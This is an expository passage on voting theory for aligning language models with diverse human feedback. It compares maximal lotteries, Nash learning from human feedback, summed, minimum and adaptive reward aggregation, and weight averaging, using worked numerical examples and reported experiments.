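Language models can produce many responses that differ only in wording. Responses are *clones* if every annotator ranks them next to each other. *Composition-consistency* requires that adding clones of a response leaves the probabilities of all the others unchanged, and that the clones split their joint probability as they would if the rule were applied to them alone. Suppose response *c* in population $P$ comes in two wordings, and four of the six annotators prefer the shorter one. Maximal lotteries still give *a* and *b* one third each, and the shorter wording of *c* gets the remaining third. Under the Borda count, adding clones can change the outcome for the other responses.

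Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. They consider rules that return one or more lotteries for each profile, along with every mixture of those lotteries. The rule must also vary continuously with the profile, return more than one lottery only for exceptional profiles, and pick the preferred response when there are two responses and one annotator.

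They also prove that a rule that returns a set of winners, without probabilities, can't satisfy both conditions. The proof uses six profiles of three responses in which *a* and *b* must both win. In one, half the annotators rank *abc* and half rank *cba*. Everyone ranks *a* and *b* next to each other, so they are clones. Since *a* ties with both *b* and *c*, all three win. In another, half rank *abc* and half rank *bca*. Here *b* and *c* are clones, everyone prefers *b* to *c*, and *b* ties with *a*, so *a* and *b* win.

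Population-consistency requires that *a* and *b* also both win in every mixture of the six profiles. These mixtures fill a solid region in the space of profiles, so ties between *a* and *b* would be common. Lottery rules avoid this problem because one of the six profiles is the symmetric one with *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, where a lottery rule can give a probability of one third to each response without also allowing *a* or *b* to be chosen with certainty.

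Brandl and Brandt, who work with numbers of voters instead of shares, prove both results under weaker background conditions. They require that adding one suitable voter always leaves a single lottery, instead of requiring that profiles with multiple lotteries be exceptional in the space of all profiles. They also show that the uniqueness theorem needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With a fixed finite supply of at least five, some other rules satisfy both conditions and occasionally return lotteries that are only approximately maximal. A language model with a length limit has a finite, though astronomically large, set of possible responses, so the uniqueness result covers it only approximately.

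### Picking an annotator at random

*Random dictatorship* draws one annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response, so a response's probability is its share of first places. When two populations merge, each response's new probability is the average of its old ones, weighted by population size. The rule is therefore population-consistent. If *a* is more likely than *b* in both populations, it also stays more likely in the union, which maximal lotteries don't guarantee.

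However, random dictatorship fails composition-consistency. Suppose three annotators rank *b* first, its clone *b′* second and *a* last, two rank *a* first, then *b′*, then *b*, and one ranks *a* first, then *b*, then *b′*. If only the two clones were available, *b* would get two thirds of the probability and *b′* one third, so composition-consistency requires them to split their combined probability of one half in that proportion. Random dictatorship gives the whole half to *b*, because the clone rankings of the annotators who put *a* first don't affect the result. It does leave the probability of *a* unchanged, so it meets the first part of the condition.

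Random dictatorship also ignores majorities. For the nine annotators together, it returns *a* three times in nine, *b* four times and *c* twice, although *a* is the Condorcet winner. A response that one annotator in a hundred ranks first and the rest rank last would appear 1% of the time. A developer could hardly accept that if the response gave dangerous advice. But random dictatorship does leave minorities some influence, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Among rules that never pick a response when there is another that everyone prefers, it is the only one that rules out gains from misreporting.

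Like plurality, random dictatorship requires each annotator's first choice, which pooled pairwise comparisons don't show. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model already resembles a random dictatorship before fine-tuning, where the voters are the people who wrote the training text and those who wrote more have more influence.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a preference model, $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the procedure. The developer fits the preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then looks for a language model that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

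$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. With $n$ annotators and no indifference, the share who prefer $x$ to $y$ is $\tfrac12 + M(x,y)/2n$, so this game is the margin game on a different scale. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is a maximal lottery. The result also holds with indifferent annotators if they choose at random when forced to pick one response. The solution wins at least half its comparisons against any rival model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) applies this guarantee to populations in which every user has a different ranking.

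Developers cannot list every possible response to a prompt, so they use self-play. The model writes several responses, and each gets a reward equal to the average share of annotators predicted to prefer it to the others. The model trains on these rewards and then writes new responses. The rewards change as the model changes, so when one response becomes too common, the responses that beat it get higher rewards and start to replace it.

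Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by asking for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population with the rankings from their colour example, where red has the highest Borda count but a majority put blue first. Standard RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, while self-play made it answer blue. When they removed green, both methods made it answer blue. When the population's preferences were circular, self-play made the model give each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF made it answer green, an arbitrary choice.

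This experiment shows that self-play can find the right lottery when the preferences are known. It had one question with three possible answers, all colours, and used the actual preference shares in the data instead of a learned preference model. A uniform sample of the colours made up 10% of each training batch, which kept the model from dropping any of them.

Evidence from realistic tasks is more mixed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that a Nash-trained model beat an RLHF-trained one in 59.8% of summarisation comparisons. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

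These gains provide little evidence about maximal lotteries. GPT-4o rated the training responses, supplied model answers and judged the final comparison, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. Each result also comes from a single run. More importantly, the practical version of the method has GPT-4o rate every response on a numerical scale and trains on pairs whose ratings differ enough. Because each response gets a single number, the ratings can't represent circular preferences. Tsai and colleagues state that this version doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees.

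Many self-play guarantees apply to the average of all the models produced during training, but developers want to deploy the last one. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, for one self-play algorithm, the last model approaches the solution at an exponential rate after an initial phase. Their proof assumes a solution that gives every response a positive probability. This excludes any prompt with a Condorcet winner, because the solution then picks only that response.

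### Merging preference models exactly

Preference models are particularly easy to merge. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. If populations $P$ and $Q$ have $n_P$ and $n_Q$ members, a random member of the union comes from $P$ with probability $n_P/(n_P+n_Q)$, so

$$\mathcal{P}_{P+Q}(y \succ y') = \frac{n_P\,\mathcal{P}_P(y \succ y') + n_Q\,\mathcal{P}_Q(y \succ y')}{n_P+n_Q}.$$

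Two hospitals that can't share their annotators' comparisons can each release a preference model. Anyone can then run both models on a pair of responses and average the outputs. If a majority in each population prefers $y$, the average also favours $y$. Agreement on the final choice can still be lost when a lottery or ranking combines all the pairs.

The formula is exact for the true shares, but fitted models add errors. Its result may also differ from that of fitting one model to the pooled comparisons. The average uses the same vendor weights for every pair, but if one vendor compared *a* with *b* 900 times and the other 100 times, pooling gives the first vendor nine tenths of the weight on that pair, however many annotators each employs.

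Reward models can't be merged this way. Suppose one population's reward model gives *a* a reward of 2 and both *b* and *c* a reward of 0, while that of another equally large population gives *a* and *b* 2 and *c* 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 2-point lead wins 88% of the time. In the merged population, *a* beats *b* 69% of the time, *b* beats *c* 69% of the time, and *a* beats *c* 88% of the time. A 69% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.8, so the first two win rates imply that *a* leads *c* by 1.6, but the third implies a lead of 2. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three win rates, even though nobody's preferences are circular.

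### What a single score leaves out

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) turn this arithmetic into a general test in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They convert each share $s$ into the reward lead it implies, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and add the leads around a loop from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*. If the shares come from a list of rewards, the total is zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In their main example, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each with a share of two thirds. The total is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$, so no list of rewards fits these shares.

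Population $P$ of the nine annotators has these shares. A reward model fitted to it gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair. If a developer merges that prediction with the true shares from $Q$, the estimated share who prefer *a* to *b* is $(6 \times \tfrac12 + 3 \times \tfrac13)/9 = \tfrac49$. The true share is $\tfrac59$, and fitting the reward model to $P$ loses the information needed to identify *a* as the Condorcet winner.

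Dong and colleagues also ask whether a better description of the responses would help. A reward model first turns each response into a list of features, its *embedding*, and responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. They split the training loss in excess of the best possible prediction into two parts:

- the *embedding loss* measures what is lost by treating different responses as the same;
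- the *agreement cost* measures how far the remaining shares are from anything a list of rewards could produce.

Richer features reduce the first part, but they can increase the second by separating responses that form cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In principle, a reward model can ignore extra features, so the best achievable total can't rise as features are added, and the observed rise presumably reflects how the rewards were fitted. When the annotators' preferences are circular, no amount of detail removes the second part, whereas a preference model can represent such preferences directly.

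### Random answers

The most obvious objection to maximal lotteries is that two people who ask the same question may get conflicting answers. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think them more suitable for frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch. A language model answers the same kinds of question millions of times, so the lottery's probabilities become shares of all the answers, though this offers little reassurance to someone who asks once about a medical dose.

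The lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, and usually over few responses. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, it gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average, even with 30 to choose from. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that one text will rarely beat every other possible text, but they argue that the model need only choose from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which each beats every response outside the group. Summaries of the French Revolution might form such a group even if none of them beats all the others.

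Exact clones do not affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close the copies are. Two paraphrases are seldom exact clones, because some annotator will usually rank a third response between them.

One might object instead that the lottery isn't random enough. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the lottery always selects it. A result by Gölz and colleagues, which Halpern and colleagues report, offers a partial defence. It assumes that each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. Let $\eta$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large $\eta$, maximal lotteries have a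 distortion of at most about $\eta/2$, the best any rule can guarantee when each annotator contributes one comparison. Bradley–Terry reward training without regularisation has a distortion of at least about $\eta$.

### Staying close to the base model

In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving away from the base model. The game then becomes

$$J(\pi,\nu) = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \nu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

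where KL measures how far a model has moved and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. This game has a single equilibrium. Population-consistency survives, as long as both populations use the same base model and the same $\tau$. The equilibrium $\pi$ satisfies $J(\pi,\nu) \ge \tfrac12$ against every rival $\nu$, and the value of $J$ in the union is the size-weighted average of its values in the two populations.

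But the penalty makes the guarantee nearly useless for separately trained models. With two responses, if a share $s$ of annotators prefer *a*, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} + \frac{s - \tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a base model that produces both responses equally often, if 60% of one population and 70% of another prefer *a*, the trained models produce *a* 73% and 88% of the time. Because the two models differ, population-consistency doesn't apply, even though both populations prefer *a*. Without the penalty, both models would always produce *a*, and the condition would apply.

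The penalty can also override the majority. If the base model produces *b* nine times as often as *a*, the model trained on the first population produces *a* only 23% of the time. The trained model is a compromise between what the annotators prefer and how the base model behaves, and there is no reason to assume the base model's behaviour reflects anyone's considered preferences.

### Errors in the preference model

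Small errors can change a maximal lottery completely. Among the nine annotators, *a* beats *b* by 5 to 4. If one person who ranks *a* directly above *b* swaps them, *b* becomes the Condorcet winner, and the lottery jumps from always choosing *a* to always choosing *b*. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus", where a model can concentrate on responses whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise. The penalty for leaving the base model softens such jumps by making the probabilities change gradually with the shares.

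Ahmed and colleagues propose training a language model to do as well as possible against the strongest rival under the least favourable preference model within a chosen distance of the fitted one. In small games with known preferences, this improved the worst-case result on every prompt they tried. On summarisation, outside language models used as judges preferred its summaries to those from ordinary Nash training in five of six configurations.

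This protection weakens the case for consistency. The proof of population-consistency relies on the payoff in the merged population being the average of the payoffs in the two separate populations. The worst case for the merged population need not be the average of the two separate worst cases, and it can be less favourable than both. A model that is optimal for each population under this method may therefore not be optimal for the merged population.

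## Training a reward model for each population and combining the rewards

A developer who has trained a reward model on each population can combine the models' rewards without pooling the comparisons. To score a response, the developer runs every model on it and combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging. The rest of RLHF doesn't change, because it still uses a single reward for each response.

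Keeping the models separate makes it easy to add a new population, since the existing models don't change. Freedman (2026) gives another reason in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Pooling everyone's comparisons aggregates their preferences implicitly, while training one model. With separate models, the developer has to choose an explicit rule for combining them, which other people can inspect, dispute and change.

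### Adding rewards keeps every shared verdict

Let population $g$ have a reward model $r_g$ and a fixed positive weight $w_g$, such as its number of annotators. The combined reward for a collection $S$ of populations is

$$R_S(x) = \sum_{g \in S} w_g\, r_g(x).$$

If the collections $P$ and $Q$ share no population, then $R_{P+Q}(x) = R_P(x) + R_Q(x)$. The rule therefore satisfies separability and reinforcement for the same reason positional scoring rules do. It is a scoring rule in Myerson's broad sense, where each population casts one ballot and its rewards are the points.

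Sums also avoid the problem that Kemeny's and Copeland's rules have with linear rewards. If every population's reward is linear, $r_g(x) = \theta_g \cdot x$, then so is the sum, $(\sum_g w_g \theta_g)\cdot x$. The combined ranking is therefore always one that a linear reward can produce, and any pair that all the populations order the same way keeps its order. The rules that Ge and colleagues examined use only rankings, whereas a sum also uses the size of each gap in reward, which only makes sense if a gap of 1 means the same thing in every population.

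### From shared verdicts to fixed weights

Economists have studied the same problem for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A language model is a lottery over responses, so a developer who compares two versions of a model by their average reward is treating reward as this kind of utility.

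Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, starts from the observation that most voting happens in steps. Small units aggregate their members' preferences first, and a second step aggregates the units' choices. The *extended Pareto* condition says what the second step should respect. For any two groups $A$ and $B$ with no members in common, and any two lotteries $p$ and $q$:

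- if $A$ and $B$ both consider $p$ at least as good as $q$, so does their union;
- if, in addition, one of them strictly prefers $p$, so does their union.

This condition combines separability and the conditions on ties from Smith's theorem, extended from single responses to lotteries. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) traces it to a 1974 work by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik.

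Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, show that the condition leads to weighted sums. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, state the theorem in full. It assumes that every individual and every pair of individuals can compare any two lotteries, and that nobody's utility is a linear combination of two other people's. Extended Pareto then holds if and only if there are positive personal weights $\lambda_i$ such that every group $S$ has the utility

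$$u_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i u_i}{\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i}.$$

Each person has the same $\lambda_i$ in every group they belong to.

The first step of the argument, which goes back to John Harsanyi in 1955, is that the utility of two merged groups must be a weighted average of their separate utilities. Baucells and Sarin illustrate this step with two people who value sums of money as follows.

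| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose the two people agree that, as a pair, they value $500 at 0.55. This gives the first person a weight of 0.8, so the pair has to value $200 at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. If they use 0.32 instead, their preference as a pair can contradict the preference they share as individuals. Compare a 60% chance of $500 with a lottery that has a 75% chance of paying $200 and a 12% chance of paying $1,000. The first person's expected utilities are 0.30 and 0.27, and the second person's are 0.45 and 0.42, so both prefer the first lottery. The pair's expected utilities are 0.33 and 0.36, so as a pair they prefer the second.

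The utilities of three people can be drawn as the corners of a triangle. The joint utility of persons 1 and 2 is a point on the side between their corners, and the joint utility of persons 2 and 3 is a point on the side between theirs. The joint utility of all three must lie on the line from the first point to corner 3 and on the line from the second point to corner 1. These lines cross only once, so the two pairs' agreements determine the joint utility of all three, as well as how persons 1 and 3 must weigh their utilities if they form a pair. Baucells and Sarin compare this to exchange rates without arbitrage. If two units of person 1's utility count as much as one of person 2's, and three of person 2's count as much as one of person 3's, then six of person 1's must count as much as one of person 3's. With $n$ people, $n-1$ such rates are enough to determine the rest.

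Baucells and Samet prove that the agreements can also come from groups larger than pairs, provided the groups form a chain in which neighbouring groups share a member, and provided each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. For example, agreements within a group of persons 1, 2 and 3 and within a group of persons 3 and 4 would together determine the utility of all four.

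The theorem rules out giving both sides equal weight in every merger, even though this sounds fair. If populations 1 and 2 merge first and population 3 joins later, the three populations' weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. If populations 2 and 3 merge first, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. Suppose *a* leads *b* by 1 point in population 1 and by 5 in population 2, but trails by 4 in population 3. Population 1 favours *a*, and so do populations 2 and 3 together, but under the first set of weights *b* is ahead by half a point.

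Dhillon made the more ambitious claim that a rule assigning a collective preference to every possible set of individual preferences must add up the individuals' utilities, after rescaling each person's in a way that depends only on that person. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that the theorem fails as stated. Baucells and Shapley's result is more reliable, but it concerns one fixed set of preferences. It keeps a person's weight the same from group to group, but leaves open whether that weight may change when somebody's preferences change.

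### Taking the lowest reward

A sum lets a large population outvote a small one. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off population can score each response by the lowest reward that any population gives it:

$$m_S(x) = \min_{g \in S} r_g(x).$$

This rule also preserves strict preferences that both collections share. Suppose $m_P(a) > m_P(b)$ and $m_Q(a) > m_Q(b)$. The lowest reward for *a* in the union comes from one of the two collections, and that same collection contains an even lower reward for *b*.

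Ranking responses by their lowest reward can violate reinforcement when responses tie. Suppose one population gives both *a* and *b* a reward of 1, while another gives *a* 3 and *b* 2. Both responses win in the first population and only *a* wins in the second, so reinforcement requires *a* to win alone in the union. But both have a lowest reward of 1, so both win. Breaking ties by the second-lowest reward, then the third-lowest and so on, fixes this. The resulting rule orders responses the same way as the sum of $-e^{-t\,r_g(x)}$ does once $t$ is large enough, and sums preserve verdicts that the populations share.

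The minimum also fails Myerson's overwhelming-majority condition, which requires a large enough electorate to outvote any fixed group of newcomers. If one population gives a reward of 1 to *a* and 2 to *b*, then *b* wins no matter how many other populations give 5 to *a* and 4 to *b*. Any population can therefore veto an option by giving it a low enough reward.

Training determines each population's Bradley–Terry rewards only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect how responses rank by the sum of their rewards, but it can change how they rank by the minimum. For example, adding 10 to one population's rewards changes none of its preferences, but may ensure that its reward is never the lowest, which would remove its veto. Taking the minimum therefore requires a common zero, which the developer can't get from comparisons.

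Training on the lowest reward for each response can also override a preference that both populations share when the model can randomise. Suppose two populations give response *x* rewards of 1 and 0, response *y* rewards of 0 and 1, and response *z* a reward of 0.4 each. A model that produces *x* half the time and *y* half the time earns an average of 0.5 from each population, so both prefer it to a model that always produces *z*. But taking the lowest reward scores *x* and *y* at 0 and *z* at 0.4, so the model learns to produce *z*. This breaks the extended Pareto condition, as it must, because the minimum isn't a weighted sum. The developer could instead take the minimum after averaging each population's reward over the model's responses, which would keep the shared preference.

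### Majorities measured in utility

Dai and Fleisig rewrite the standard voting conditions for reward models, and average utility meets all of them. In their set-up, annotator $i$ gives response $a$ the reward $\theta_i \cdot a$, where $a$ is also the response's list of features, and the developer wants a scoring function $f$ for the whole population. Each condition has a margin $\varepsilon$:

- *Unanimity*: if every annotator's reward for *a* exceeds their reward for *b* by more than $\varepsilon$, then $f(a) - f(b) > \varepsilon$.
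- *Condorcet consistency*: the same conclusion follows if the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ on average over annotators.
- *Consistency*: the same conclusion follows if the function fitted to any sufficiently large subset of annotators puts *a* ahead by more than $\varepsilon$.

If $f$ is the average of the annotators' rewards, it satisfies the first two conditions immediately. Every rule satisfies the third condition as Dai and Fleisig word it, because the whole population is a large subset of itself. But average utility also satisfies the stricter version, in which the subsets are disjoint and together make up the population, because an average of gaps larger than $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

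This doesn't contradict the theorem that no rule can satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner, because Dai and Fleisig's second condition uses the average strength of preference rather than majorities. Suppose three annotators prefer *a* to *b* by 1 and two prefer *b* to *a* by 4. The average favours *b* by 1, so their "Condorcet consistency" requires *b* to score higher, although *a* is the Condorcet winner in the usual sense. Many people would find *b* a sensible choice here if these strengths could be measured.

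### Log-odds are not utilities

With two responses, Bradley–Terry reward training sets the gap between their rewards to the logarithm of the odds that a population chooses one over the other. If 90% prefer *x*, the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.197$, regardless of how strongly those people care.

Suppose 90% of one population of 100 annotators prefer *x* to *y*, while 36% of another population of 300 do. A developer trains a reward model on each population's feedback and adds the rewards, weighting them by population size.

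| Population | Prefer *x* | Prefer *y* | Reward lead of *x* | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 annotators | 90 | 10 | 2.197 | 1 | 2.197 |
| 300 annotators | 108 | 192 | −0.575 | 3 | −1.726 |
| All 400 | 198 | 202 | | | **0.471** |

The sum favours *x*, but 202 of the 400 annotators prefer *y*. The two populations already disagreed, so merging them hasn't overturned a shared verdict. The failure is more basic, because adding rewards can go against the majority even when there are only two responses. In that case, the Borda count, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries all follow the majority, as does a size-weighted average of the two populations' preference models.

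Because of the logarithm, a given change in support affects the reward lead more when support is near 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% support for *x* adds 0.41 to a population's reward lead, while moving from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. If a population is unanimous, the best-fitting lead is infinite, so the population's influence depends on how the developer limits rewards during training.

The result also depends on how the annotators are divided into populations. A single model fitted to all 400 annotators gives *y* a lead of 0.02. Someone who wanted *x* to win could put as many of its supporters as possible in one population. Suppose *x* has only 153 supporters, and 99 of them are in the population of 100, where *x* leads by 4.595. The remaining 54 are among the other 300, where *x* trails by 1.516, or 4.549 after weighting. So *x* wins with the support of 38% of the annotators. The rule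 is consistent for any fixed list of populations, but that doesn't stop someone with an interest in the result from choosing the list. Brandl and colleagues wanted consistency partly to protect against that kind of manipulation.

Adding log-odds is reasonable in one situation, when everyone in a population has the same utilities and the minority choices are random errors. A 90% majority then indicates a larger difference in utility, relative to the noise, than a 64% majority. But if the annotators are all sure of their answers and want different things, the percentage shows only how many people hold each view, not how strongly they hold it. Real feedback contains both random errors and disagreement, and the fitted reward doesn't separate them.

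Modelling each annotator individually doesn't completely solve the problem. Freedman points out that in a Bradley–Terry model, scaling up a person's rewards has the same effect as making them choose what they prefer more reliably. A person who answers consistently therefore gets large rewards and more weight in the sum. They may care more than others, or they may just have read the instructions more carefully.

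### Putting everyone on one scale

*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds the results across people. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. With two responses, each annotator gives 1 to the preferred response and 0 to the other, so the sum is a count of votes, and *y* wins by 202 to 198. Dhillon suggests viewing the rule as a generalisation of May's theorem on majority rule to larger sets of options.

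Rescaling works here because it starts from individuals, but applying it to whole populations discards the size of each majority. Suppose all 190 annotators in one population prefer *x*, while in another population of 210, 107 prefer *y* and 103 prefer *x*. Each rescaled model gives 1 to its population's favourite and 0 to the other response. After weighting by population size, *y* beats *x* by 210 to 190, although 293 of the 400 annotators prefer *x*.

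The scale also depends on which responses count as the best and the worst. An election has a list of candidates, but a language model's responses can be arbitrarily bad. If the developer adds a response that only one person finds appalling, that person's other utilities move closer together, and they lose influence over choices among the other responses. But merging populations doesn't change anybody's scale as long as the list of responses stays fixed, so the sum remains separable.

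### Federated experiments

In *federated* RLHF, a central server trains the language model and each group keeps its own data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this arrangement to compare four ways of combining the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that favours groups the model has served badly so far. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2 2B predicted how people would answer. Each country compared the predictions with its own opinions and returned a reward, and the server combined the rewards and updated the model.

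Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, refined the adaptive rule and tested it on three small models, with both the global survey and a survey of American demographic groups. The rule keeps a running average $h_g$ of the rewards from each group and gives the group the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

A group whose past rewards are 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. The combined reward is $\log\big(\tfrac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $N$ is the number of groups. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average.

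Both studies included a task in which the model ranks answers by their popularity in a group. The model gets credit for each answer it puts in exactly the same position as in the group's ranking, with more credit for higher positions, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The scores for Gemma 2 2B on the global survey were as follows.

| Combined reward | 2025: average group | 2025: worst group | 2026: average group | 2026: worst group |
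|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the survey | – | – | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.511 | 0.461 |

The 2026 paper's main result is that the adaptive rule improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging, from 0.359 to 0.461 in the last column. But averaging had left the worst group well below its score before training, and the adaptive rule's gain over that earlier score is 6%. In the American survey, the adaptive rule beat averaging on the ranking task by 0.006 to 0.020, and the minimum did better for the worst group on two of the three models.

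The two studies' results for averaging also conflict. For the worst group, averaging produced the best score in the 2025 study and the worst in the 2026 study, although both used the same survey and base model. (The text of the 2025 paper gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its table lists this figure as the average.) The results seem to depend on training details at least as much as on the rule, so choosing a rule on this evidence would be rash.

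In both columns, however, training on the minimum reward isn't the best way to raise the worst-group score. The example with *x*, *y* and *z* suggests a reason. The server takes the lowest reward for each question, whereas the worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. A model can do well on the worst-group score by pleasing different countries on different questions, but training on the minimum discourages this.

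These scores compare the language model with predicted survey answers, not real ones. Many countries answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used a second model, PluralLLM, to predict each group's answers and treated the predictions as correct. The training rewards came from the same predictions. The scores therefore show how well the language model learned to match PluralLLM, whose predictions may differ from what people in each country would answer.

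Neither study tested consistency under merging directly, which would require training a model on two sets of countries separately and then on their union. Algebra guarantees consistency for the average and the minimum, at least for the combined reward. The adaptive rule has no such guarantee, because a group's weight depends on how well the model has performed for it, which in turn depends on which other groups took part. Suppose two collections each contain one group that favours *a* and one that favours *b* equally strongly. If the groups that favour *a* lag behind in both separate runs, *a* gets the higher reward in each, but if the groups that favour *b* lag behind in the joint run, *b* gets the higher reward there.

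### A jury of reward models

Another way to deal with incomparable scales is to use only the order of each model's rewards. In Freedman's system, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Doubling all of a juror's rewards leaves its ranking unchanged, so people don't gain influence by being more decisive.

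The developer first learns a few *reward bases*, functions that capture the main ways annotators' preferences differ. Each annotator's personal model is then a short list of weights on those bases, which the developer can estimate from a handful of comparisons. As people's values change, annotators can join or leave the jury while the bases stay fixed.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The bases were six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and Freedman set each century's typical weights by hand. Personal models fitted to the simulated comparisons ordered 86% to 91% of new pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then chose among responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The four voting rules were plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and instant runoff (the single transferable vote with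 one winner). Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner.

All four rules picked the same response in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three with jurors from all three centuries. On gender equality and on marriage, the mixed jury chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality and instant runoff, but the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count and Copeland's rule. With three questions and invented annotators, this can illustrate but not prove that the choice of rule matters more when populations differ, which is also when a developer would most want to keep a separate reward model for each population.

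Voting on rankings removes the problem of scale but again requires choosing a voting rule. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because it is immune to clones, but instant runoff doesn't always keep a winner that two juries share. The Borda count always keeps a shared winner but isn't immune to clones.

### Averaging weights instead of rewards

Running a separate reward model for every population takes a lot of compute when each model is a large neural network. Averaging the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, reduces this by producing a single model to run in their place.

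In Freedman's set-up this is equivalent to averaging the rewards. If annotator $n$ has weights $w_n$ and a response has the basis values $\phi(x)$, then

$$\frac1N \sum_{n} \big(w_n \cdot \phi(x)\big) = \Big(\frac1N \sum_{n} w_n\Big)\cdot \phi(x).$$

So if each of two groups has averaged weights that rank *a* above *b*, the average for all their members does too. The same proof applies to any reward models that share fixed features and differ only in a final linear layer.

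It doesn't cover networks that differ in earlier layers, because their rewards aren't linear in all the weights. For example, a toy two-layer network could compute a response's reward as $u \cdot v$ times its length. One population's model has $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, and the other's has $u = -1$ and $v = -3$. Both models multiply length by 3, so they give the same rewards and score longer responses higher. Averaging their weights gives $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, and the resulting model scores shorter responses higher.

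PluralLLM averages model weights. Each group trains on its own data and sends only its changes to the model to a server, which averages them. Starting from shared weights makes a clash as severe as the one in the toy network less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the averaged model keeps a preference that the groups' own models share. A developer can look for reversals by running the averaged model on pairs that the separate models order the same way, but this check covers only the pairs tested. Adding the rewards keeps the shared order on every pair, but it requires running all the models.

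## Whether a reward model trained on pooled comparisons keeps shared verdicts

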